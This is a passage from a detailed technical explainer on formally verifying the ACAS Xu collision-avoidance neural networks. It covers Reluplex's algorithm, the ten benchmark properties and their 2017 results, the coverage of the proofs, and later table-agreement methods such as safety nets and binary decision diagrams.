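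To prevent this, Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each pair. When a pair's count reaches five, which Katz and colleagues found worked well in their experiments, Reluplex splits the search into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. In the example, switching the second unit off fixes f₂ at 0, so f₁ has to supply the whole 0.5, and the solver arrives at the solution above. If one branch leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the other. If both branches lead to contradictions, there is no solution below that split.

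Reluplex takes this two-part design from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine a search through logical choices with a specialised procedure for a domain such as arithmetic. In Reluplex, the search manages the splits, and the specialised procedure does the simplex steps and repairs. Splitting on every unit at the outset would again produce 2^300 linear programs, so Reluplex splits only on units whose repairs repeatedly fail.

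### Tighter bounds

Repairs are useful for finding a counterexample, but proving a property requires closing every branch. Most of the savings there come from tightening the bounds. Any equation in the tableau limits the variable on its left-hand side:

lowest possible value = Σ (positive coefficient × lower bound) + Σ (negative coefficient × upper bound)

The solver finds the highest possible value the same way, with the lower and upper bounds swapped. If a hidden unit has *b* = 2p − 3q, where p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 0.5, the lowest possible value of *b* is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. This unit is on for every input in the region, so the solver can set *f* = *b* and never has to split on it. A unit whose *b* can never rise above zero is always off. Each unit the solver fixes narrows the bounds in later layers, which may let it fix more units there.

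The small network from the worked example shows how splits and bounds work together. Suppose x may now lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. The query asks for a y of at least 1.5. As with the two-unit network in the first section, the bounds alone allow y to be as high as 2, so the solver has to split. It starts with the first unit:

- If the first unit is on, x is at least 0. Then b₂ is at most 0, so the second unit is off and y = f₁, which is at most 1.
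- If the first unit is off, f₁ is 0 and y = f₂, which is at most 1.

Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The two units have four possible combinations of active and inactive states, but one split was enough because it also determined the second unit's state.

On the public networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units fixed all the others. A complete tree of 30 splits has about a billion branches, roughly 10^81 times fewer than the 2^300 from splitting on all 300 units. Tightening bounds also takes time, so their program did a little after each pivot and went through all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

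The solver can also use bounds to identify which earlier splits caused a contradiction. Suppose it is eight splits deep and finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If both bounds follow from the first five splits, the last three did not contribute to the contradiction. The solver can undo all three at once instead of trying their other branches, each of which would fail for the same reason.

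Another shortcut works only for finding counterexamples. If the lowest possible value of *b* is a tiny negative number, such as −0.000001, the solver can treat it as zero and regard the unit as always on. This ignores a small part of the possible inputs. Any counterexample the solver finds this way is valid, but if it finds none, it must also check the ignored inputs before concluding that the property holds.

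### Why the method is sound and complete

Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is both sound and complete, on the assumption that it calculates exactly.

A SAT answer is correct because the solution satisfies the original equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. A pivot only rewrites the equations, and an update recalculates every variable that depends on the one it changes, so the assignment satisfies the original equations at every step. Because the bounds only get tighter, an assignment within the final bounds is also within the original ones. Reluplex returns SAT only when all the ReLU pairs are consistent as well, so its solution is a real input to the network together with the values that input produces.

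If a counterexample exists, the solver cannot answer UNSAT. Pivots and updates leave the set of solutions unchanged, and tightening removes only values that no solution can have. At a split, the counterexample's value of *b* is either at least zero or at most zero, so the counterexample remains a solution in at least one branch. The simplex method cannot find a contradiction in that branch, because the counterexample satisfies all the conditions there. At least one branch therefore always stays open.

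Completeness requires some strategy that always finishes. One is to split on every unit first, which leaves a finite number of linear programs. The simplex method solves each in a finite number of steps if its rule for choosing pivots prevents endless loops. The strategy Reluplex uses also finishes, because it allows only a limited number of repairs per pair before a split and there are only 300 pairs to split on. A query may still take too long to finish in practice, and if it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor refuted.

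The 2017 version of this argument has a small gap. The split rule, as printed, changes only the bounds on *b*. It does not force *f* to equal *b* when the unit is on or 0 when it is off, but the completeness proof relies on both. The solver can easily fix this by adding the missing equation or bound at each split, as a later version of the rules does.

### Rounding errors

The program that Katz and colleagues ran uses floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest, so its calculations are not exact. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. A large query can take millions of pivots, each with many multiplications and divisions, and exact fractions would accumulate enormous numerators and denominators.

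Rounding errors can grow during a pivot. For example, solving a = 0.00000001x + z for x gives x = 100,000,000a − 100,000,000z, so an error of 0.0000000001 in z becomes an error of 0.01 in x. A standard precaution is to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. The program also substitutes its current values into the original equations after every 5,000 pivots and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 0.000001, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations in a short series of pivots. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

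These measures make a wrong answer less likely, but Katz and colleagues say they do not guarantee soundness. The proof in their appendix covers the algorithm, while the results on the public networks come from a program that only approximates it. The encoding also treats the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas an aircraft's computer would round the results as it ran the network.

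Rounding errors are a much greater risk for UNSAT answers, which are the ones that count as proofs of safety, than for SAT answers. A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by feeding it to the network and looking at the scores. An UNSAT answer comes with no comparable check, so a rounding error could close the one branch that contained a counterexample and the output would look the same.

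Katz and colleagues suggested two remedies for future work: repeating the critical calculations in exact arithmetic, and having the solver produce a proof that other software could check. Some of them later built a newer solver, Marabou. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe its second version. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) took up the second remedy in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, after other researchers had found errors and numerical problems in existing verifiers. Their verifier records a proof of its answer, and a separate program, simple enough to trust, checks the proof.

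## The ten properties and what was proved

Reluplex can only check properties that someone has specified. Katz and colleagues wrote ten for the public networks, and other researchers have tested their own solvers on them ever since. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

Each property consists of a region of encounters, a condition the scores must meet there, and the networks it applies to. Two of the ten concern the score for clear of conflict (COC), three forbid certain advisories, and five require the same advice throughout a region. If a property applies to only one network, the last column gives that network's previous advisory and τ value.

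| | Claim | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| | *Score for clear of conflict* | |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score is at most 1500 | all 45 |
| 2 | Same situation: the score is not the highest, so COC is not the worst advisory | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory |
| | *Forbidden advisories* | |
| 3 | Intruder close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship: no COC | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close, directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship: no COC | 42 |
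| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turns | COC, 100 s |
| | *Consistent advice in a region* | |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | COC, 0 s |
| 6 | Intruder far away: COC | COC, 0 s |
| 8 | Large vertical separation: COC or weak left | weak left, 100 s |
| 9 | Intruder nearby: strong left, despite the earlier weak right | weak right, 5 s |
| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | strong left, 20 s |

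### From a description to a query

These descriptions are much looser than the properties themselves. The example query in the previous section was property 3. Here are properties 1 and 6 in full, next to the range of inputs that the networks accept:

| | Property 1 | Property 6 | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | at least 55,947.691 ft | 12,000 to 62,000 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction θ | any | at least 0.7 rad (40°) to either side | −π to π rad |
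| Intruder heading ψ | any | −3.141592 to −3.136592 rad | −π to π rad |
| Ownship speed | at least 1,145 ft/s | any | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | at most 60 ft/s | any | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Required output | COC score at most 1500 | COC score lowest | |

The solver needs these limits on the rescaled inputs that the network actually receives. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several solvers, gives the converted numbers for property 1. With the output condition negated, the query is:

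- distance between 0.6 and 0.67986
- both angles between −0.5 and 0.5
- ownship speed between 0.45 and 0.5
- intruder speed between −0.5 and −0.45
- COC score above 3.991, which is 1500 after rescaling

The conversion also explains the odd limit of 55,947.691 ft, which is simply 0.6 on the rescaled axis.

Property 1 takes one query per network. Property 6 takes eight, because the direction to the intruder has two separate ranges (left and right), and in each range any of the four turn advisories could score better than clear of conflict.

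### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 property-network pairs. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and timed out in five. The times below are totals across all networks for each property, excluding timeouts.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
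| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The finished runs add up to about ten days of computing. Property 3 took 11 minutes per network on average, while property 6 took more than two days on a single network. A larger region usually leaves more hidden units that can be either on or off, so the solver has to split more often. Property 7 covers every input its network accepts, and Katz and colleagues blame the timeout on this large region and on the particular network.

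Even the slow proofs required searching only a small part of the possible tree. For property 1, the deepest chain in each network's search averaged 47 splits. A complete tree of that depth would have about 10^14 branches, but Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the competing solver Neurify, includes a second set of Reluplex timings. On the six properties that Reluplex had proved for every network it tried, the new times are 12–24% longer than those from 2017, so the original figures look reliable. The paper also reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that satisfy it. If both are among the 35 refuted networks, the correct count is 33. Running the two counterexamples through the networks would have exposed the mistake.

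The comparison with general-purpose solvers used different, simpler queries. Katz and colleagues ran eight queries on two of the networks, each checking whether a given output could reach a given value. Besides Gurobi, whose results the previous section described, they tried four SMT solvers with the same time limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the eight. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSat solved the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Reluplex took 2 to 93 seconds per query. The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs and used exact arithmetic. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison shows that Reluplex was better at finding inputs. It did not test which solver was better at proving that no such inputs exist, which is the harder task for a safety claim.

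### What the counterexamples showed

Property 2 failed on nearly every network, but Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, which implies that the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The solver could not detect an error in the property because it only checks whether a network satisfies the property it is given.

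This explanation seems incomplete. A preference for the previous advisory would explain why one turn scores better than clear of conflict, but in a counterexample to property 2, all four turns score at least as well, including those in the opposite direction. The table's penalty on clear of conflict after a turn may be part of the reason, since property 2 doesn't limit direction or heading and so includes encounters where the penalty applies.

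A counterexample also doesn't show how common the failure is, because a property counts as "refuted" whether one input in the region violates it or many do. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead computes bounds on the probability of a violation, and applies this method to all 36 networks for property 2.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real defect in the network, which disagreed with the table as simulations had already shown. In this property, the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, and the previous advisory was weak left. The network should have advised clear of conflict or weak left, but it chose something else. This is probably the most useful of the 2017 results for an engineer, because it gave the developers a specific input to examine and a reason to retrain.

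Later work has also found counterexamples to properties 3 and 4, but probably only because other researchers test them on more networks. Katz and colleagues left out the three networks for which the previous advisory is clear of conflict and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. With at least a minute before the aircraft lose vertical separation, clear of conflict can be correct even if the intruder is directly ahead. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the annual competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which makes 186 combinations instead of 171. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports violations of both properties. If the 2017 proofs are right, these violations must come from the three omitted networks and are not evidence of a defect.

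### How much of the input space the proofs cover

A proof gives no information about encounters outside its region. Since property 7 spans the whole input space of its network, the sizes of the other regions follow from their ranges. For property 1, the distance limit keeps 7.9% of the full range and the speed limits keep 5% each:

0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

| Property | Part of one network's input space | Outcome |
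|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 mostly proved, 2 mostly refuted |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million | proved |
| 4 | zero volume, because ψ is exactly 0 | proved |
| 5 | 1 in 176 million | proved |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 | proved |
| 7 | all of it | timed out |
| 8 | 1 in 920 | refuted |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million | proved |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 | proved |

The 2017 proofs cover an average of about 0.02% of the input space across the 45 networks, and nearly all of that comes from property 1. The first network (previous advisory clear of conflict, τ = 0) has the highest coverage, at most 0.07%.

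Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 require the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 or 0.6 degrees of exactly opposite to the ownship's. Without this limit, property 6 would cover 62% of the input space and nearly match its description, "if the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC". With the limit, it covers 0.05%. The proof does not cover an intruder that is equally distant but crossing at a right angle.

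Volume is a crude measure of importance because it counts every combination of inputs equally. Most of the space consists of distant intruders, and a small region close to the ownship could matter far more. But not every close region is important. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they pass each other in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 ft sideways in that time. The proof therefore rules out an absurd output when the advisory can hardly affect the outcome. It does not show whether earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft apart, which depends on the whole encounter.

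Each of properties 5 to 10 also applies to only one network. A proof that the first network advises clear of conflict in some region does not extend to the other 44, which have different weights. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the split into 45 networks happened to make each property easier to verify. However, a claim about the whole system needs 45 proofs.

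### Who chose the properties

The ten properties came from the five researchers themselves, two of whom, Julian and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks. The five thanked an FAA employee for comments but did not trace any of the properties to an aviation requirement, and the standard for ACAS Xu was not published until more than three years later.

Katz and colleagues started from plots that show the ownship from above, with each possible intruder position coloured by the advisory the network would give. The colours form large uniform areas, but the plots come from a finite set of samples, so the network could still give a wrong advisory at a point between them. The team therefore looked for three kinds of properties: no unnecessary turns, no inconsistent advice inside a uniform area, and no strong turns when τ is high.

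This is a sensible way to test a new solver. It is less convincing as a safety argument, because people who already know where a network behaves well can choose regions where a proof is likely to succeed. The ten properties also don't refer to the look-up table, so a network could satisfy them all and still disagree with the table almost everywhere outside the regions they cover.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracts candidate properties from a network's internal on/off patterns. For one ACAS Xu network, the method produced 3,600 candidate regions of inputs, and the solver proved all of them in about a minute each on average. ACAS Xu experts confirmed that one of the extracted properties was valid and new to them. This approach depends less on which properties engineers think to check, but it describes what the network does, so someone still has to judge whether the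 network should behave that way.

### Small changes to the input

The 2017 paper also tested local robustness, which can be checked without deciding which advisory is correct. A network is δ-locally robust at a point if its advisory stays the same whenever each input changes by at most δ. Concern about robustness comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a correctly classified picture can make a network misclassify it.

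Katz and colleagues tested one network's robustness at five arbitrary input points, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. Three points were robust at every δ, and the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The proofs took between one second and four hours, generally longer for larger δ.

The values of δ presumably refer to the rescaled inputs. In that case, 0.01 corresponds to about 600 ft of distance, 3.6 degrees of angle and 11 or 12 ft/s of speed, and 0.1 to ten times as much. An advisory that stays the same across 6,000 ft and 36 degrees in each direction is well inside a region where the network gives only that advisory. An advisory that changes within 3,000 ft and 18 degrees may be near a boundary where it should change, so the six counterexamples are not necessarily errors.

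*DeepSafe* (2017) ran into the same difficulty. It grouped inputs with the same advisory into clusters and used Reluplex to search each cluster for an input with a different advisory. Reluplex found such inputs in six clusters. ACAS Xu experts accepted several of them as valid counterexamples but considered them border cases of little importance. Five points are also very few. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* examined 25 points on one network and described even that as a tiny sample.

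Robustness at every point would be a far stronger result, and *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that a certifiable system would need it. Katz and colleagues require that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each of the five scores differs by at most a small amount ε. They limit changes in the scores because the advisory itself must change somewhere in any network that gives more than one. To check this requirement, the solver has to encode two copies of the network, which doubles the hidden units to 600, and search the whole input space instead of a small region. Katz and colleagues managed this check only for networks much smaller than those for ACAS Xu.

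## Checking a network against the whole table

The look-up table gives an advisory for every state on its grid, so an engineer can go well beyond ten selected properties and require the network to give the same advisory as the table everywhere. This requirement, called table agreement, doesn't involve choosing regions, and every disagreement counts as an error, without any debate about whether the property was right.

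The drawback is that a network passes even if it copies a bad advisory from the table, because the table defines the correct answer. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues accept this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) because the tables are part of the standard, which aviation authorities recognise. They consider the ten properties too weak for certification.

On the grid, the check only requires comparing the network with the table in every state, so it needs no solver. None of the networks described so far would pass, so something has to correct their errors. Real encounters almost always fall between grid points, where it is less clear what agreement with the table means.

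### The right answer between grid points

Suppose a table has grid points at 5,000 ft and 7,000 ft, with these invented costs:

| Distance | Clear of conflict | Strong left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 10 | 4 | strong left |
| 7,000 ft | 3 | 5 | clear of conflict |

A system that uses the nearest grid point switches advisories at 6,000 ft. A system that interpolates linearly between the two costs of each advisory switches at 6,500 ft, where both advisories have a cost of 4.75. The two systems therefore issue different advisories for an intruder at 6,200 ft, even though they use the same table.

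Sources disagree on how ACAS Xu reads the table between its points. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point, and *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* describes the version for small drones the same way. Christensen and colleagues write that the original table-based systems interpolate. A network follows neither rule exactly, because its scores vary continuously and it can switch advisories at any distance. Proving that a network agrees with the table over a continuous region therefore requires first deciding which answers to allow there.

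### Proving agreement box by box

Damour and colleagues allow any advisory that the table gives at a neighbouring grid point. They cut the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are grid points, and then proceed as follows:

1. For each box, collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
2. Prove that the network gives only advisories from this set anywhere in the box.
3. If the proof fails, add the box to a list and store the table's entries for it. This stored extract is the safety net.
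4. In flight, find the box that contains the current encounter. If the box is on the list, use the table's entries, and otherwise use the network.

A network with many errors is still usable under this scheme, but it needs a larger safety net. The scheme also covers every point inside a box, which testing at grid points cannot do.

In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that one. In the other 13%, about 40,000 boxes, the network may give any advisory found at a corner. If an intruder is almost straight ahead, for example, some corners may have strong left and others strong right. The network may then give either advisory anywhere in the box, and it could alternate between them as the intruder moves. Such a box passes the check even though the network may disagree with the table inside it, whichever way one reads the table.

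The proofs first used DeepPoly, which calculates upper and lower bounds on the scores and went through all the boxes in about 15 minutes. DeepPoly is sound but incomplete, and it often returned "unknown" where the scores of different advisories were close. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for another 48 to 63 hours on the remaining boxes, depending on the networks. Most of these boxes were in regions where the system orders a turn.

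The study covered only a small part of the encounters. Damour and colleagues fixed τ at 0, the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, which left three variables and 304,000 boxes. They say these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", since slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but the results don't prove anything about other speeds, even an ownship speed of 437 ft/s. Varying both speeds, with τ still fixed at 0, would produce about 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, the complete solvers would need 240 to 320 days on the same computer.

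*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* joins neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into larger boxes, so no box is mixed. It then uses Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check that the network gives that advisory throughout each box. If a box fails, the program divides it and measures how much of its volume passes. Joining points greatly reduces the number of queries, but it leaves out the space between boxes with different advisories, where errors are most likely. The experiment also sampled only about 1% of the boxes. Even inside these boxes, the networks did not always give the expected advisory.

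### How large the safety net is

The reported sizes for the 2021 system conflict. Damour and colleagues state in their text that the failed boxes take up 974 kB for the public networks, 4.1 kB for newly trained networks of the same shape, and 4.0 kB for new networks whose layers shrink from 128 units to 16. Each box takes 24 bytes, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners, so there are about 40,600 failed boxes for the public networks and about 170 for each of the new sets. The reported sizes leave out the table entries that the system needs in those boxes, so the complete safety net would be somewhat larger.

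Christensen and colleagues instead report 162 kB and 39 kB for the new sets, which would be about 6,800 and 1,600 boxes. They also report 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks, and Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the 45 public networks. These network sizes cannot be right if they refer to the weights, because at 53 kB per network, 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of the public ones. Two members of the 2021 team give much smaller figures for the networks elsewhere. Claviere (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, gives 2.4 MB, and Pagetti (2023) gives 3 MB.

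Whichever box count is correct, the retrained networks with the same shape as the public ones failed in at most a sixth as many boxes. This supports the earlier suspicion that the public networks score poorly against newer tables largely because they were trained on a different one.

The safety net is this small only because the study fixed three of the table's variables. Boniol and colleagues cite a later thesis by Clavière that fixed only one, and there the networks and safety net together take up about 65 MB. That is far less than the 944 MB of a full table, but almost all of the 65 MB is stored table data.

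### Sweeping every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared networks with their tables only at the grid points. They ran the networks for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, on every state in both tables. Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, they stored the right one.

Each network was trained five times, and the best result was kept. Training the networks to learn only which advisory is best, instead of reproducing the scores, improved agreement considerably. The last row of the table below is an added calculation of the space a plain list of advisories would need, with one byte per state and no network.

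| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in all parts together | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| States where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States where they are wrong | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole system | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

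(A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, about 5% more than a megabyte.)

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB flight computer mentioned earlier, but for both, the plain list is smaller than the network with its safety net. A state's position in the list identifies it, so the list needs no coordinates, whereas each stored VCAS correction takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. Packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to 17 MiB.

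The paper reports memory reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. It measures both from 4 GiB, the memory needed for the full ACAS X tables, rather than from the size of the tables these networks replaced. At four bytes per score, the HCAS table would need about 41 MiB and the VCAS table about 1,250 MiB. The real reductions are therefore closer to factors of nine and six. They come from dropping the scores, since the plain list saves even more memory without a network.

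### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues claim "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". The claim holds because the sweep covers every state in that space and the safety net corrects every error the sweep finds. An important restriction is that the claim does not cover inputs between the discretized states.

In flight, their system rounds each measured encounter to the nearest grid point before consulting the safety net or the network. The network therefore never receives an input between grid points, so its behavior there cannot cause harm. The complete system behaves exactly like the look-up table read at the nearest point.

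Rounding the inputs introduces errors. In HCAS, the grid values for the direction to the intruder are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 ft, a 4.5-degree shift moves the intruder about 1,000 ft sideways, twice the 500 ft horizontal separation below which a near mid-air collision can occur. The advisory is then correct for an encounter slightly different from the real one. The original table has the same weakness if it uses the nearest point, but a network need not have it. Julian and colleagues thought their first network had fewer near mid-air collisions than its table because the network's scores varied smoothly between grid points. Rounding the inputs removes this possible advantage.

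The guarantee also applies only to the simplified systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, while the standard covers speeds up to about 1,013 ft/s. Its range ends at 56,000 ft, while the standard's extends to about 85,000 ft for head-on encounters. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified product.

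Checking only the grid points is far faster. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, one pass through all 36 million VCAS states would take about half an hour, whereas Damour and colleagues needed two days or more to prove agreement inside 304,000 boxes. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous regions for future work.

### Storing the advisories exactly

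Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer, with identical parts stored only once.

Take an invented rule with three facts about the intruder: turn if it is near and is either ahead or approaching, and otherwise fly on. A table for this rule has eight entries, one for each combination of facts. A diagram needs only three questions:

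1. Is the intruder near? If not, the advisory is clear of conflict. If so, go to question 2.
2. Is it ahead? If so, turn. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is it approaching? If so, turn. If not, the advisory is clear of conflict.

The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. If the first question is whether the intruder is ahead, "is it near?" has to appear in two places, because a yes leads straight to a turn when the intruder is ahead but to another question when it is not. The diagram then has four questions. With millions of states, a bad order can make the diagram much larger.

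To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in binary. The distance, with 41 values, and the two angles, with 39 each, need six bits apiece, while τ and the two speeds need four apiece. Every state becomes a string of 30 bits, and each question in the diagram is whether one particular bit is 1.

Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the diagram stays smaller if their bit strings are similar. In ordinary binary, however, going from 3 to 4 flips all three bits, from 011 to 100. The team instead used a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in a single bit. For example, 3 is 010 and 4 is 110. Software then searched for a good order of questions. For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, this cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

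The diagrams have no approximation error. Boniol and colleagues converted each one into a C program and compared it with every entry in its table. The compiled programs take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or 11.9 MB for all five, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. They are smaller partly because they leave out the scores. But Boniol and colleagues put a single advisory's share of each table at about 94 MB, roughly one byte per state, and even the largest program is more than 30 times smaller than that.

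The diagrams are also fast. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, evaluating a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and 6 milliseconds at most, while evaluating the network took 514 microseconds on average and 16 milliseconds at most. Either would be fast enough for one look-up per second, but the difference matters more when the system has to make hundreds of look-ups.

### Whether a network is still necessary

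These results leave little reason to use a network for one intruder at a precisely known position. The diagrams are exact and fast, and they need no safety net. The five diagrams are larger than the public networks (2.4 MB), but those networks make errors, and correcting the errors takes more space than the diagrams do.

The best argument for a network is that it supplies scores, which ACAS Xu adds up to handle several intruders and uncertain positions, and adjusts in flight with online costs. A diagram that stores only the best advisory cannot support these uses. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder, and estimate that storing the costs would take about 15 more bits, which would make the diagrams substantially larger. They suggest treating the large clear-of-conflict regions separately to save space, but have not yet built such a version.

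This argument does not help the networks of Christensen and colleagues, which also learned only the best advisory. It does apply to networks trained on scores, like those of Damour and colleagues. But their safety net guarantees only the advisory for each intruder by itself, and that is not enough when the system adds up scores. In this example with invented costs, the lowest total wins:

| | Left | Clear of conflict | Right |
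|---|---|---|---|
| *Table* | | | |
| Intruder A | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Intruder B | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | **24** | 30 |
| *Network* | | | |
| Intruder A | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Intruder B | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | **28** | 30 | 30 |

The network gives the same advisory as the table for each intruder separately, left for A and right for B. It overestimates the cost of clear of conflict by 3 each time, which changes neither advisory, so comparing only these advisories would not reveal the errors. But when the costs for the two intruders are combined, the errors change the advisory from clear of conflict to a left turn.

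The network is therefore most useful in situations that these studies' definition of table agreement does not cover. A stronger safety net could limit the error of every score and store the table's scores wherever the network exceeds the limit. It would probably be much larger, since Julian and colleagues found that their first network changed the order of the top two advisories in almost a quarter of all states. None of the studies discussed here built one, so the choice is still between exact advisories for one intruder and approximate scores for several.

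### Do the ten properties hold on the tables?

Boniol and colleagues also used their diagrams to test the ten properties from 2017. For each property, they built one diagram for the region of encounters and another for the required outcome. They combined these with the table's diagram to find states in the region where the table does not give the required outcome. If there are none, the property holds at every grid point in the region.

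Six of the ten properties held on every table they applied to, and four failed on some. Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks do not hold for the tables the networks are meant to imitate. The comparison with the 2017 results is less dramatic:

| Property | Previous advisories for which the table fails | Networks tested in 2017 | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
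| 1 | COC, strong left, strong right | all 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | COC, strong left, strong right | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 5 | weak right, strong right | COC, 0 s | proved |
| 7 | weak left, weak right | COC, 100 s | timed out |

The 2017 proof of property 5 covered only the network whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. The table for that advisory satisfies the property, so the failures for other previous advisories do not contradict the proof. There was no proof of property 7, and its failures also involve other previous advisories.

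Property 2 had already failed on almost all the networks, so its failure after strong turns is consistent with that result. The 2017 claim does not cover the failure after clear of conflict. The mismatch is after weak turns, where the tables satisfy property 2 but at least 17 of the 18 corresponding networks violate it.

Only the result for property 1 might contradict a 2017 proof. The three tables that fail it correspond to 27 networks, and Reluplex proved the property for at least 23 of them. But one bad state makes a table fail, so the bad states could all belong to the four networks on which Reluplex timed out. The public networks were also probably trained on a different table.

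It is also unclear what Boniol and colleagues tested for properties 1 and 2, because the paper does not explain how they encoded them. Property 1 limits the score for clear of conflict to 1500, and property 2 requires that this score not be the highest. A diagram that stores only the best advisory does not contain these scores.

Properties 1 and 2 cover the same region, and they pass and fail on exactly the same tables. This would happen if the test for both was whether the table advises clear of conflict. A failure would then mean only that the table advises a turn somewhere in the region. That alone violates neither original property, since the score for clear of conflict could still be second-best and well under 1500. Boniol and colleagues confirmed their counterexamples against the original tables, which contain the scores, but they do not say whether they checked the scores or only the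 advisories.

The successes should also be treated with some caution, because narrow regions contain few grid points. Property 3 covers directions to the intruder within 3.4 degrees to either side, while the table's angles are more than nine degrees apart on average. The region probably contains just one value for each angle and one or two distances, so "valid" here means that a few states passed. Properties 3 and 4 also passed on the entire table for the previous advisory "clear of conflict", although some public networks for that advisory with a τ of at least 60 seconds appear to violate them. The tables may advise a turn in those states, or the 2026 test may have left out the high τ values.

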